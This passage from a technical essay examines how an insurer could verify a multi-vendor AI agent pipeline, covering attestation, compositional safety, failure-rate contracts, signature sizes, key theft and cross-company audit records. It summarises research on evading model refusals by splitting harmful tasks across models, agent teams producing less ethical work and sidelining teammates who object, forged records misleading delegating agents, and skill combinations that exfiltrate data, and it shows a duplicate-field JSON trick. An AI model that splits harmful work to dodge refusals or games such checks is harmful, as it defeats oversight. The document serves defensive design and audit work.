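A Web Proof is a notarised transcript of an encrypted web connection. Saved traffic alone doesn't prove what M returned, because both ends of an ordinary connection share the same secret keys, so B could have written the reply itself. In a Web Proof, a third party called a notary takes part in the connection, so B can't invent the transcript alone. When B shows the proof to the insurer, it can hide parts of the transcript, such as its password for M's service.

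A TEE proxy is a small program in protected hardware that makes the call and signs the response. It is cheaper to run than Web Proofs. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as price feeds, but prefer Web Proofs for calls that contain secrets. Neither method requires M's host to change its service.

To pass off a false output when every step has a proof, B has to falsify at least one step and get that step's verifier to accept a false proof. If a reading has three steps and each verifier would accept a false proof at most once in a million attempts, B's chance of success in one attempt is at most three in a million. The verifier also has to check that each step's output text is the next step's input. Otherwise B could combine genuine steps from three different claims.

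Grigor and colleagues measured the overhead of Web Proofs at typically under three times a direct call. The overhead grows with the length of the text, not the size of the model, so Web Proofs suit short exchanges with very large models better than long documents. Keeping a connection open for several messages spreads the set-up overhead across them. They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that combines Web Proofs with a TEE proxy and attaches a proof to each of its periodic decisions. The overhead matters less for an agent that acts occasionally than for one that answers customers all day.

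VET assumes that outside services behave as described. A Web Proof would show that certain text came from M's web address, but M's host could still have used a cheaper model to write it. VET therefore checks B, and B needs another way to check M.

It also leaves B free to choose among genuine results. B could process the invoice ten times, keep the answer it prefers and submit that one with valid proofs. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim to authenticate the outputs a host delivers, and their goal for later work is an agent that its host can't covertly influence.

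### When B has checked M and A has checked B

Suppose A checked B's evidence and B checked M's. The insurer has seen only A's evidence and wants to know whether it can rely on M. Forough and colleagues count this among the field's open problems. They warn that protecting one component does not protect its neighbours, because memory, tools and messages cross from one protected area to another.

Trust can pass from B to M under certain conditions, and the insurer would need the same four to hold between A and B:

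1. The check has to be part of B's measured program. If the approved reader can't call a model without first checking its evidence, then B's measurement shows that the model passed. If an employee can turn the check off in a settings file, B's report has to cover that file too.
2. B's standard must be at least as strict as the insurer's. B may accept any recent version of M's server, while the insurer accepts only 7.1.
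3. The machine B checked must be the one that answered, which requires evidence tied to the connection.
4. B's check must be recent enough for the insurer as well as for B.

The last condition is easy to miss because the reports' ages add up. AgenTrust's gateway treats a report as fresh for 24 hours by default. If the insurer, A and B all used that limit, the insurer could accept a day-old report from A, which was based on a day-old report from B, which was based on a day-old report from M. The insurer would then be relying on a three-day-old description of M's server, even though every company had followed its own rule. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* says that most attestation still checks a machine only when it starts, so the description could be even older.

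The insurer could avoid relying on B's judgement if B forwarded M's evidence, or a trusted verifier's signed result, and the insurer applied its own list of versions and its own age limit. It would then have to do the same for every component in the pipeline, including ones it had never heard of.

The two approaches also fail differently when somebody forges a report. If the insurer relies on B's check, an attacker who can forge B's report can claim that B checked M, or that B called a different model. The insurer then has no reliable information about the components behind B. If the insurer had M's evidence, it would at least know what M's server was running, but not whether B had used M's answer.

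## Why valid certificates do not add up to a safe pipeline (2024–2026)

Suppose the insurer does all this checking for claim 4471 and finds that every token verifies, the hardware evidence is genuine, and agents A to D and model M all hold current safety certifications. The insurer then knows that each component passed its own test, but nobody has tested the five together.

Company B's reader might have permission to open claimants' files, including their bank details, but no way to send anything outside the pipeline. Agent D might be able to email repairers but have no access to the files. An assessor who checked each agent separately would correctly conclude that neither could send a claimant's bank details to a stranger, but the pipeline can do so once the reader's output feeds Agent D.

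Spera (2026) proves a general version of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The proof treats abilities as items in a set, with rules such as "anyone who has both u and v can also do f". An agent with only u or only v can't do f, but the two agents together can. Spera says the example is intentionally minimal and the idea is old, since security researchers have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. The structure is therefore common, but the proof doesn't establish how often it leads to harm.

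### Acceptable alone, harmful together

In the early evidence, an attacker chose the models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful programming tasks in two. A leading model did the difficult part, which was harmless by itself, and a weaker model that rarely refused did the easy, harmful part. Across 300 test cases, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded because it refused, and Llama alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best because it wasn't capable enough. Some pairs gained much less, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus. Opus also wrote the test questions and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are very unlikely to explain an increase from 3% to 43%.

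The insurer's suppliers aren't trying to cause harm, so a study without an attacker is more relevant to them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams of agents and single agents the same 12 business tasks, in which the most profitable answer was often unethical. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1. In a sample of 74 consulting proposals, human raters gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents' work 0.72. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left out ethics because it wasn't part of the job. When other agents raised concerns, their teammates stopped emailing them.

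With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and a hospital task but stayed the same in a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the OpenAI models they tried. A better model may therefore solve the problem for one kind of work but not another, and only a test of the whole team would show which.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that a system's safety depends on how its agents are arranged, not on the properties of each agent. The Opus results count against such a strong claim. Changing only the model closed most of the gap in two of three settings, while varying the structure of 90 consulting teams made little difference.

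The closest parallel to agent D is an agent that makes a decision from another agent's reading. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, put forged records among genuine files and asked questions about 180 invented facts. In Claude Code, Opus 5 either searched the files itself or relied on a report from Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgeries changed from right to wrong:

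| Test | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads and answers | Strong model relies on the cheaper one | Strong model relies on a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries | 99 | Not run | 122 | Not run |

Delegation caused no errors when the files contained no forgeries, and relying on an equally strong model was about as safe as reading the files directly. The errors with forged files may be partly due to what the cheaper model left out of its reports. Each forgery lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In the Claude Code test with several forgeries, Opus pointed this out all 180 times when it opened the files, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. Opus accepted the false claim after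 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the other 84. In the test with one forged note, however, the omission made no clear difference. Opus also took about half as many steps when it delegated, so it may have checked less, but Wang and Mannby haven't tested whether that caused the errors.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. That roughly fits the tests with one forged note, but 75 wrong answers is well below the 136 that Haiku gave alone. Haiku was also not a safe component, since one forged note misled it in 12% of cases, and a strict certification test would have caught this. The lesson for the insurer is that D, however good its certificate, works from B's summary and never opens the invoice.

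Combinations also matter inside a single agent. Users can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts from public registries. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from one registry and found 651 whose permissions were acceptable individually. An automatic scan of the 211,575 pairs formed by those skills flagged 22% for risky combinations, such as reading files and sending data out, which a scan of one skill at a time would miss. After a human audit of 200 flags, they estimated that about 18% of the flags were real, or very roughly 4% of all pairs.

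Whether an agent uses such a combination depends heavily on its model. When Wang and colleagues directly requested a harmful action, Haiku 4.5 took at least the first step in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The skills therefore determined what an agent could do, but they didn't make the model less careful.

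Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, did find an effect on judgement. An agent approved 27.0% of risky requests when it first received advisory notes from another skill, up from 15.7% without them. Similarly, if C added a remark such as "this claim looks well documented" to its fraud score, D might treat the remark as approval, even though C has no authority to approve a payment.

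### Guarantees with conditions attached

Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to combine parts that they have tested separately. In such a contract, the supplier guarantees some property of a component as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. Before connecting B to D, an engineer would check that the properties guaranteed for B's output satisfy the conditions on D's input.

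Suppose that agents A, B, C and D each have a contract that allows a failure in at most 1% of claims. The chance that at least one of them fails on a given claim is then at most the sum:

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 4%

This is called the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. If the failures are independent and each agent fails exactly 1% of the time, the chance that all four succeed is 0.99⁴, so the chance of at least one failure is:

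1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.94%

The two results are close because two agents rarely fail on the same claim. If all four always failed on the same claims, perhaps because they used the same model, the figure would be only 1%.

Both calculations no longer hold if B's outputs fall outside the inputs on which D was tested. Suppose the assessor tested D on summaries with a single total, and B starts reading invoices with several subtotals. B's summaries are accurate and D's certificate is still true, but D's 1% failure rate doesn't apply to the new summaries. D might fail on all of them, so if they make up 3% of B's output, the insurer has to raise its bound from 4% to 7%. If nobody knows their share, the insurer has no useful bound.

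A change in the mix of claims can also raise D's failure rate, even if every input meets D's written conditions. Suppose D fails on 0.5% of simple claims and 10.5% of complex ones. Its average failure rate was 1% in testing if 5% of the test claims were complex, but it rises to 5.5% if half of the insurer's claims are complex.

D's software could enforce some conditions. For example, it could reject any summary with more than one total, which would replace an unknown risk with a delay. It couldn't reliably enforce a condition such as "contains no hidden instructions". The sum also leaves out any failure that no contract covers. Emailing a claimant's bank details might break none of the four contracts, because B's covers accurate reading and D's covers accurate reports.

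The idea of contracts with failure rates appears in earlier peer-reviewed work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about language-model agents, cites a 2011 journal article by Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay on probabilistic contracts for systems with random behaviour. That article predates today's agents, whose inputs are mostly free text and much harder to describe in a contract.

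Two designs address parts of the problem. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists sufficient conditions for combining the controls on several agents. One is that data from an untrusted source stays labeled untrusted until somebody explicitly clears a specific value for a specific use. Under that rule, the $48,000 that the claimant hid in the invoice would have reached D still marked as untrusted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a check each time engineers combine two modules. It also tracks which guarantees depend on which conditions, so if a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can find the affected contracts.

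### CRSA-1

*Compositional Runtime Safety Attestation Protocol for Multi-Principal AI Systems* (Fields, 2026) proposes putting such contracts into attestation tokens. The proposal, called CRSA-1, is self-published and not peer-reviewed. Each token would state the component's input conditions, its guarantee, its maximum failure rate and how long the contract stays valid. Fields adds a term for the gap between one component's output and the next one's input conditions, like the 3% above.

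The owner of a pipeline declares a failure budget, and each token records how much of it the pipeline has used. The insurer's four agents use 3.94%, so they would fit within a 5% budget. The 3% gap between B and D would raise the total to 6.8%, and under the rules no later component could then accept the pipeline's output.

Agents that work in loops use up the budget quickly. If each round fails with probability δ and the owner accepts a total failure rate of Δ, the largest number of rounds is:

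K = ln(1 − Δ) / ln(1 − δ), rounded down

With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per round and an overall target of 1%, an agent may run 100 rounds. With a failure rate of 1% per round and an overall target of 5%, it may run only five. The formula applies only if each round's output meets the conditions for the next round. Fields allows a different formula for loops in which errors shrink, and forbids a certificate for any other loop. Many agents feed their own free text back into the next round, so showing that either formula applies would often be hard.

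Combining components can also reduce risk. If three readers each fail 1% of the time and D uses the majority answer, the failure rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the readers fail independently. If all three call model M, the rate could stay close to 1%.

The inputs to the arithmetic are a bigger problem than the arithmetic itself. Fields lists typical failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, but company Q's test of B's reader had 500. The guarantees concern matters such as the variety of a model's output and memory errors in an overheating chip, which don't show how often a reader follows hidden instructions. Fields accepts that a valid certificate can miss the property that matters, and that no budget covers abilities that emerge only when components are combined.

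CRSA-1's performance claim is also inconsistent. Fields promises overhead below 0.1%, but allows 100 microseconds per record against a model step of 35 to 70 milliseconds, which gives 0.14–0.29%. Either figure would be acceptable in practice, and both are design targets rather than measurements. The licence may be a bigger obstacle, because it forbids modified versions and any commercial use without permission.

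### Scoring combinations or certifying the whole

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) presents the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for managing the identities and access rights of AI systems. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest that an agent's hardware evidence could cover a fixed set of skills, so that a relying party would know nobody had altered or added one. They note that approved skills may still combine into a capability nobody approved, such as sending out confidential data, and call this the composition problem.

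Kurtz and Krawiecka's remedy is to score each request as the agent makes it. The score reflects how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, how unusual it is for this agent and how well it fits the task. If the score is high, a separate model compares the request with the task description. If the request fits, it may go ahead with extra logging. Otherwise, it is blocked or sent to a person. They call this a research agenda and haven't tested the weights or thresholds.

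Scoring would probably stop D from emailing bank details to a stranger, if D's company knew that the text contained bank details. It would help less against the altered invoice, because paying $48,000 fits the task of settling claim 4471 as well as paying $4,800 does.

The insurer could also check combinations before processing any claims. Wang and colleagues built a tool that compares an agent's combined permissions with ten forbidden patterns in less than a millisecond. The tool can't find dangers outside those patterns. The insurer would also need each supplier's full tool list, but B's certification contains only a hash of its list.

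The alternative is to certify the whole pipeline as one version, identified by a hash over its components and the connections between them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a system of agents is itself just a bigger agent. An assessor can therefore test the pipeline as a single agent, by feeding in invoices and checking the payment recommendations. The result would include mismatches between B and D, shared failures and harms that no contract mentions, as long as they occur in the test. It would also give a tighter bound on the failure rate. About 300 test claims without a failure would support a rate below 1% for the whole pipeline with 95% confidence, while four separate certificates at 1% each support only 4%.

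Such a certificate is hard to keep current. If each of the five components changes once a month, the pipeline has 60 versions a year. If three versions of each are in use at once, there are 243 possible combinations. The connections between components also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that the same agents can give very different results in a different order, and Agent A may choose a new order for every claim.

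To arrange the test, the insurer would also need its suppliers to agree. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation can impose its own rules on a whole claims pipeline only if it controls every agent.

A certificate for the whole pipeline shouldn't carry over to its parts either. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that every skill in a safe combination is also safe. The proof works because it defines safety by a list of capabilities, and the combined list contains each skill's own. The same doesn't hold for behaviour. The pipeline might be safe only because a payment check catches D's mistakes, and another insurer could use D without that check.

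For a small pipeline with a fixed route, certifying the whole pipeline seems better. The insurer could use component certificates to rule out unsuitable suppliers, then repeat an automated test of the full pipeline after each change. Contracts would help it decide how much testing each change needs. If B begins to report several subtotals, D needs new tests as well, while fixing a spelling mistake in C's prompt may need only the standard run.

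## Checking a chain across vendors (2026)

A test of the whole pipeline covers only the component versions it ran. To learn whether those versions handled claim 4471, the insurer still has to check the claim's records, which five suppliers wrote, each using different tools.

Suppose the insurer has collected every token behind agent D's report. Its verifier, the program that checks them, would work through these steps:

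| Step | What differs between vendors | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find each issuer's key | Website, certificate or shared registry | The key is missing, out of date or an impostor's |
| 2. Decode the tokens | JSON or CBOR, and the names of the fields | The verifier misreads a field or doesn't know it |
| 3. Recompute the hashes | Original bytes or a canonical encoding | An honest record looks altered |
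| 4. Check the signatures | Algorithm and size | The verifier doesn't support the algorithm, or accepts a weak one |
| 5. Check dates, status and reuse | Lifetimes, clocks and how often lists come out | A stolen key or a copied record still passes |
| 6. Look for gaps in the graph | Which components issue tokens at all | A missing record looks like the end of a path |
| 7. Apply the insurer's policy | How much evidence each supplier can offer | The insurer refuses honest work or pays on weak evidence |

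Many of these failures have innocent causes. If the verifier reports only "invalid", the insurer can't tell whether company C has a formatting bug or somebody has forged its fraud score. The verifier should report which token failed and at which step.

### Finding the right key

The verifier reads the issuer's name in a token and looks up that company's key outside the token. It can rely on a key included in the token only if a party it trusts has vouched for that key.

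*AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes signed receipts for model and tool calls. Each receipt contains a hint that helps the verifier find the right key. The draft defines the hint as the first 16 bytes of the key in hexadecimal, which would take 32 characters, but its example has 16 characters, or 8 bytes. If one programmer followed the definition and another the example, their software might fail to find each other's keys.

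Rotzin recommends publishing keys in a registry but gives no rules for who may join it. Whoever runs the registry should at least check that an applicant is a real company, that it controls the key (by asking it to sign a random number), and that somebody there will respond if the key is stolen. Company A could run the registry, but A also chooses which document readers get work, so it could keep out a reader it didn't like. An industry body would have less reason to do that, though somebody would have to pay for its checks.

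The insurer could keep its own list, but A also needs to recognise B, and B needs to recognise M. Without a shared registry, each company repeats the same checks, and a supplier that changes its key has to tell all of them.

Companies in different countries may also be subject to different registries. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group on identity for people and agents in July, backed by 54 governments. One of its aims is to avoid the problems of digital credentials, which still work poorly across borders. A technical standard can specify how an agent proves its identity, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

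### One record, two hashes

Once it has the keys, the verifier decodes the tokens and recomputes the hashes that link them. Both sides need the same canonical encoding for this, and sorting the fields and removing spare spaces isn't always enough:

| Two ways to write the same thing | After sorting fields and removing spaces | After RFC 8785 |
|---|---|---|
| Total first, or currency first | Same hash | Same hash |
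| 4800, or 4800.0 | May differ | Same hash |
| "Zoë" with one character for ë, or with e and a separate accent | Different hashes | Different hashes |
| The number 4800, or the text "4800" | Different hashes | Different hashes |

Rotzin's draft uses RFC 8785, a canonical form of JSON. It prevents the mismatch in the second row by setting one way to write every number. Without that rule, a Python program might write a total as 4800.0 and a JavaScript program might write it as 4800. By design, the standard does not change text, so the name of a claimant called Zoë could still cause a mismatch if B's software and the insurer's store it differently.

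The opposite error is more dangerous, because it gives two different records the same hash. RFC 8785 treats numbers as JavaScript does, and JavaScript's standard number type can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992. Policy number 9,007,199,254,740,993 would be rounded down to 9,007,199,254,740,992, so otherwise identical records about the two policies would have the same hash. Companies can avoid this by writing long identifiers as text.

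Repeated fields are a similar trap. Take this record:

```
{"total":4800,"total":48000}
```

When a JSON record repeats a field, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. If a record gives the total as $4,800 and then as $48,000, a verifier that keeps the first value approves $4,800, while the payment system may read $48,000. The verifier should reject any record with a repeated field, and it has to check for one before an ordinary JSON library drops one of the values without warning.

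A simpler approach is to hash the exact bytes that the supplier signed. This avoids canonical encoding, as long as everyone keeps those bytes. If a company splits a token into database columns and rebuilds it three years later for a dispute, the result may not match the signed bytes. The insurer should therefore store each token exactly as it arrived, even if it also copies the fields into a database.

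### The size of thirty signatures

The verifier should take the signature algorithm from the registry's entry for the key, not from the token. AFiR records the algorithm in each receipt and supports older algorithms during a transition. If the verifier accepts whatever algorithm a receipt specifies, an attacker can choose the weakest one still supported.

Ed25519, a common algorithm with short signatures, would be the weakest against a large enough quantum computer, which could work out a private key from the public one. ML-DSA-65, which NIST standardised in 2024, is designed to resist this attack, but its signatures are much larger. If each edge between companies needs three signatures (one from the parent, one from the child, and another from the child on its completed record), a pipeline with ten such edges needs thirty.

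| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Thirty signatures | 1,920 bytes | 99,270 bytes |
| One public key | 32 bytes | 1,952 bytes |

Storing the signatures for a million such claims would take about 2 gigabytes with Ed25519 and 99 gigabytes with ML-DSA-65, and neither is expensive. Sending the larger signatures is harder than storing them, because many web servers by default reject a request header longer than about 8,000 characters. One ML-DSA-65 signature takes 4,412 characters as text, so two wouldn't fit. The companies would have to put them in the message body or send a link to them.

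The five companies could also use both algorithms. All the edges would have Ed25519 signatures, and each company would sign the hash of the finished graph with ML-DSA-65. Together the signatures would take 18,465 bytes, and the five large ones would protect every record that the graph's hash covers. But all five companies would have to be available when the claim finished, and each would have to decide whether to sign a hash that covers records it may not be allowed to read.

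Rotzin's draft describes a "384-byte receipt" signed with ML-DSA-65. This can't be the size of a complete receipt, because the signature alone is more than eight times as long. The draft defines a receipt as containing the signature, and its example has a field for it. AFiR also supports the smaller ML-DSA-44, but its 2,420-byte signatures wouldn't fit either. The 384 bytes might hold the hashes and identifiers, with the signature stored elsewhere. In that case, the verifier would have to fetch the signature before checking anything, and the total size would still be over 3,600 bytes.

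Rotzin reports that signing takes 0.785 milliseconds, which is plausible. He also reports about 7 milliseconds from signing to confirmation on Base, a public blockchain. But Base has normally added a block every two seconds, so that figure probably covers only sending the transaction.

Rotzin says that AFiR has handled live traffic since June 2026 and calls it the first production implementation for pipelines with several agents. If so, it is further along than most such designs. However, the figures are his own, and the draft doesn't name any company that checks receipts issued by another. According to the draft, without special hardware, the reliability of a receipt's claim about which model ran depends on how well the operator protects its keys. If company B ran AFiR without that hardware, the insurer would still have to trust B about which model it used.

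### Retired keys and stolen keys

Rotzin recommends replacing signing keys every 90 days. If the insurer keeps claim records for seven years, its verifier will need about 28 old public keys for each supplier. A registry that deletes a key when it expires would make every older record impossible to check, so it should keep the key and mark the dates:

| Company B's key | In use | Status |
|---|---|---|
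| B-3 | 3 July to 1 October 2026 | Retired normally |
| B-4 | From 1 October 2026 | Stolen on 7 October at 08:00, reported at 11:00 |

A record signed with B-3 in August is still valid, but the date inside it doesn't prove when it was signed. Someone who finds an old copy of B-3 in December could sign a false record and date it August. Requiring a receipt from a transparency log would expose the forgery, because the forger can't get a receipt dated August.

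The stolen key is a harder case. B signed its record for claim 4471 at 09:14 on 7 October, after the theft but before anyone noticed. A log receipt from that morning doesn't prove the record is genuine, since the thief could have registered a false one at the same time. A's co-signature would be better evidence if A checked the task before signing. Otherwise, B has to read the invoice again and sign with a new key.

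The theft also affects later claims until the news reaches the insurer. Suppose the registry publishes its list of withdrawn keys every hour, the insurer downloads the list every four hours, and its verifier remembers a successful key check for 15 minutes. In the worst case, the delays add up like this:

- 08:00: the thief copies the key.
- 11:00: B notices and tells the registry.
- 12:00: the registry publishes its next list.
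- 16:00: the insurer downloads it.
- 16:15: the verifier forgets its last successful check and starts rejecting the key.

At 200 claims an hour, the insurer would have to recheck 1,650 claims it had accepted. Downloading the list every ten minutes would reduce this to about 880. Even with instant updates, the first 600 would still need rechecking, because B didn't yet know about the theft.

The insurer should therefore record which key signed each claim so that it can find any affected claims later. It could also hold payments until the next morning and check the keys again. Few claimants would notice the delay, and the second check would have caught this theft.

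### The same record at a second insurer

An attacker can reuse a genuine record without having a key. For example, they could copy B's record of the plumber's invoice and present it to a second insurer to support another claim. The second insurer has never seen the record's nonce, so the usual check for reuse doesn't help.

If B includes the insurer's name and the claim number in the text it signs, the second insurer can reject the record without contacting anyone. This doesn't stop someone from replaying the record to two of the first insurer's own servers, so those servers need to share a list of used nonces. The list would be small, since the nonces from five million records take 160 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

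AFiR gives each receipt a unique number, called a nullifier, to prevent reuse, but the draft doesn't explain how separate verifiers would share the numbers they have seen. Competing insurers might not want to share them, since each could estimate how many claims the others handle.

### When a signature or a record is missing

A co-signed edge fails if the parent is offline when the child finishes. Suppose a pipeline has ten such edges, each with a different parent whose signing service is available 99.9% of the time. If the outages are independent, about 1% of claims will have to wait for at least one signature. At 99% availability, nearly 10% would have to wait.

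A could instead sign a ticket in advance that lets B do one task before a set deadline. B would no longer need A's signature at the end, but the ticket couldn't include the hash of B's result, so A's signature would show only that it had ordered the work. Alternatively, B could pass on its result at once and collect A's signature later, while the insurer held the payment. The insurer would then need a time limit for the signature, because A might put off signing until it knew whether the claim had gone wrong.

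Some components won't issue a token. Sweeney, an engineer who is building a service for delegating credentials, gives the example of an agent that shops for a customer across many retail sites. Some of those sites don't support OAuth and recognise a visitor only by a session cookie. The insurer's archive could be similar if it runs on twenty-year-old software that accepts only a password.

The insurer could refuse any claim with a missing record. This is safer for a single claim, but it lets anyone who can take one signing service offline stop all the insurer's payments. Refusing everyone who can't be verified can do a lot of damage. In June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

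The alternative is to accept a marked gap, which is a signed note that a record is missing. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats the absence of hardware evidence as a fact worth recording. For a call to the old archive, B could record the time, the hashes of its request and of the file it received, and why there is no token. The insurer would still depend on B's word for that step, but it would know which step lacked a token.

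If the insurer accepts marked gaps too easily, though, B can run a cheap model in place of M and falsely report that M issued no token that day. Red Hat's checks on agent cards have the same weakness, since they let unsigned cards through. The registry should list which components normally issue tokens, so that the insurer can treat a gap at the old archive as routine but ask for an explanation of a gap at M.

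There is no common rule to copy. Biometric Update reported from an industry conference that companies have ideas about how to deliver evidence about agents but still have to work out what to require and when. A sensible starting point would be to accept gaps at listed components for small payments and have a person open the original documents for larger ones.

None of this helps with an unmarked gap, in which B calls another model without disclosing it. The insurer might detect this by comparing records from both sides. If B's tokens for September show 9,400 calls to M and M's bill shows 9,900, the 500 extra calls need explaining. If B called a model the insurer doesn't know about, the insurer has no second set of records to compare.

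### A common design for audit records

Kühlewind and Birkholz want both sides to keep records as a matter of course. Kühlewind works at Ericsson, and Birkholz co-wrote the IETF's architectures for attestation and transparency logs. They published their design in May 2026 and revised it in September. It has four types of record, which for claim 4471 might look like this:

| Type | Example | Who would make it |
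|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Jo Tan asks agent A to process the claim | The insurer's claims system |
| Delegation | A lets B read the claim until 09:30 | Agent A |
| Action | B fetches the invoice from the archive | Agent B, with a matching record from the archive |
| Authorisation transition | B's permission starts, narrows, expires or ends early | The insurer's authorisation server |

The last type of record is useful for old claims. An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what B was allowed to do at 09:14 on 7 October, even if the insurer has since changed B's permissions many times.

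A shared context sent with each request, perhaps in a web header or an access token, connects the records. It contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the previous event, the name of the acting agent, and the person or company that agent acts for. No central system has to match the records as they come in, because every company uses the same identifiers.

Kühlewind and Birkholz make attestation and transparency logs optional. B could sign its own records, or it could add hardware evidence of what was running. Separately, it could register the records in a log so that nobody could deny them later. An auditor who wants stronger evidence can ask for both. But a later passage describes attesting and logging important records as the normal procedure, so the draft isn't entirely clear about how optional these are.

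The draft also leaves unsettled who keeps the records. It requires an auditing service separate from the agent, because outsiders don't have to accept an agent's own records as evidence. But the September revision added an option in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agent's operator. It might still be an improvement for the insurer, because A would hold a copy of B's record and B couldn't change it without detection.

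In the draft's examples, records refer to one another by identifier, not by hash, so B could write two versions of a record under one identifier. Nennemann's tokens have the same weakness. The draft describes its field names and encodings as placeholders. It also leaves open whether companies would use JSON or CBOR, and the same record would have a different hash in each.

According to the draft, the design cannot address a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among operators in every role, or a model whose goals differ from its user's. It is meant for investigations after the event and does not cover using records to block an action as it happens.

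### What the records reveal

The insurer could learn more from a full set of records than its suppliers would like. The records would show that company B's document reader is mostly a call to M, how many calls B makes, and how long each takes. The insurer might decide to hire M directly.

Kühlewind and Birkholz explain how the shared context alone can leak this. The job identifier shows that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is, the list of agents identifies every earlier participant, and the references between events show how the work is organised. They point out that people already use similar data from ordinary monitoring systems to profile accounts and plan attacks. Even a log entry that contains only a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

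The people behind the requests have more at stake. Flanagan compares knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of the instruction can reveal far more than a record of the visits. In the insurer's pipeline, the instructions might mention an injury, a divorce or a suspicion of fraud.

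Companies can hide some of this by signing hashes of the details instead of the details. Suppose B's record has six fields: the claim number, total, claimant's name, bank account, model and output. B adds a different random string to each field, hashes the six results separately and signs the list of hashes. B can then reveal a field by handing over its value and random string, so it can show D only the total and a regulator only the model and output, and both check the same signature. Without the random strings, anyone could work out a short value, such as a fraud score, by hashing every possibility.

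With this method, D sees six hashes and one revealed field, so it knows that B held back five fields. A partial Merkle proof reveals less about what was left out. D could use one to prove that B's record belongs to the graph for claim 4471 without showing the insurer whether the graph also contains a fraud score, or two fraud scores that disagree.

To prevent this, D could sign a complete outline of the graph that gives each record's type and links but omits names and contents. The insurer would see that one fraud scorer fed into the report without learning which company runs it. This works only if the companies are willing to reveal how the work is structured, because the insurer can't check for gaps without seeing how the records link. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that this structure is one of the things that leak. The outline also can't show a step that nobody recorded.

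Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when work leaves a company, an opaque identifier could replace the list of earlier agents, and only that company would know what it stood for. B could use one in place of M's name to keep the name hidden for longer. But if the identifier is a random number, B can decide after a dispute begins which supplier it meant. A hash of M's name and a random string would prevent B from changing its answer. B should also give an encrypted copy of the answer to an auditor, in case B goes out of business or refuses to cooperate.

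### The AUDIT proposal

Kühlewind and Birkholz hope to turn their design into standards. The IETF often holds an open session, called a "birds of a feather" (BoF), before it decides whether to form a working group on a new subject. Kühlewind requested one in May for the July meeting in Vienna (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The proponents, who also included Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, expected about 100 people to attend.

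They mainly argued that each existing tool records only part of what happens. OAuth covers permission, attestation covers the state of a machine, and ordinary logs cover events inside one company, but there is no standard way to connect these records across companies. The architecture draft gives the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passed through the traveller's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the traveller cannot find out which of them went wrong. The proposed group would have written the common formats but left others to decide what companies must record.

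People on the IETF's mailing lists mostly wanted to change the proposal, not to stop it:

- Thomas Fossati noted that it overlapped with at least four existing groups, which he called "both good and bad", and suggested telling those groups early.
- Sweeney objected that it would work well only where every service supports OAuth. He asked for a form of evidence that doesn't depend on how a service logs people in, and for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or fixed keys. His own product would benefit from such work, but the old archive shows that the problem isn't limited to shopping.
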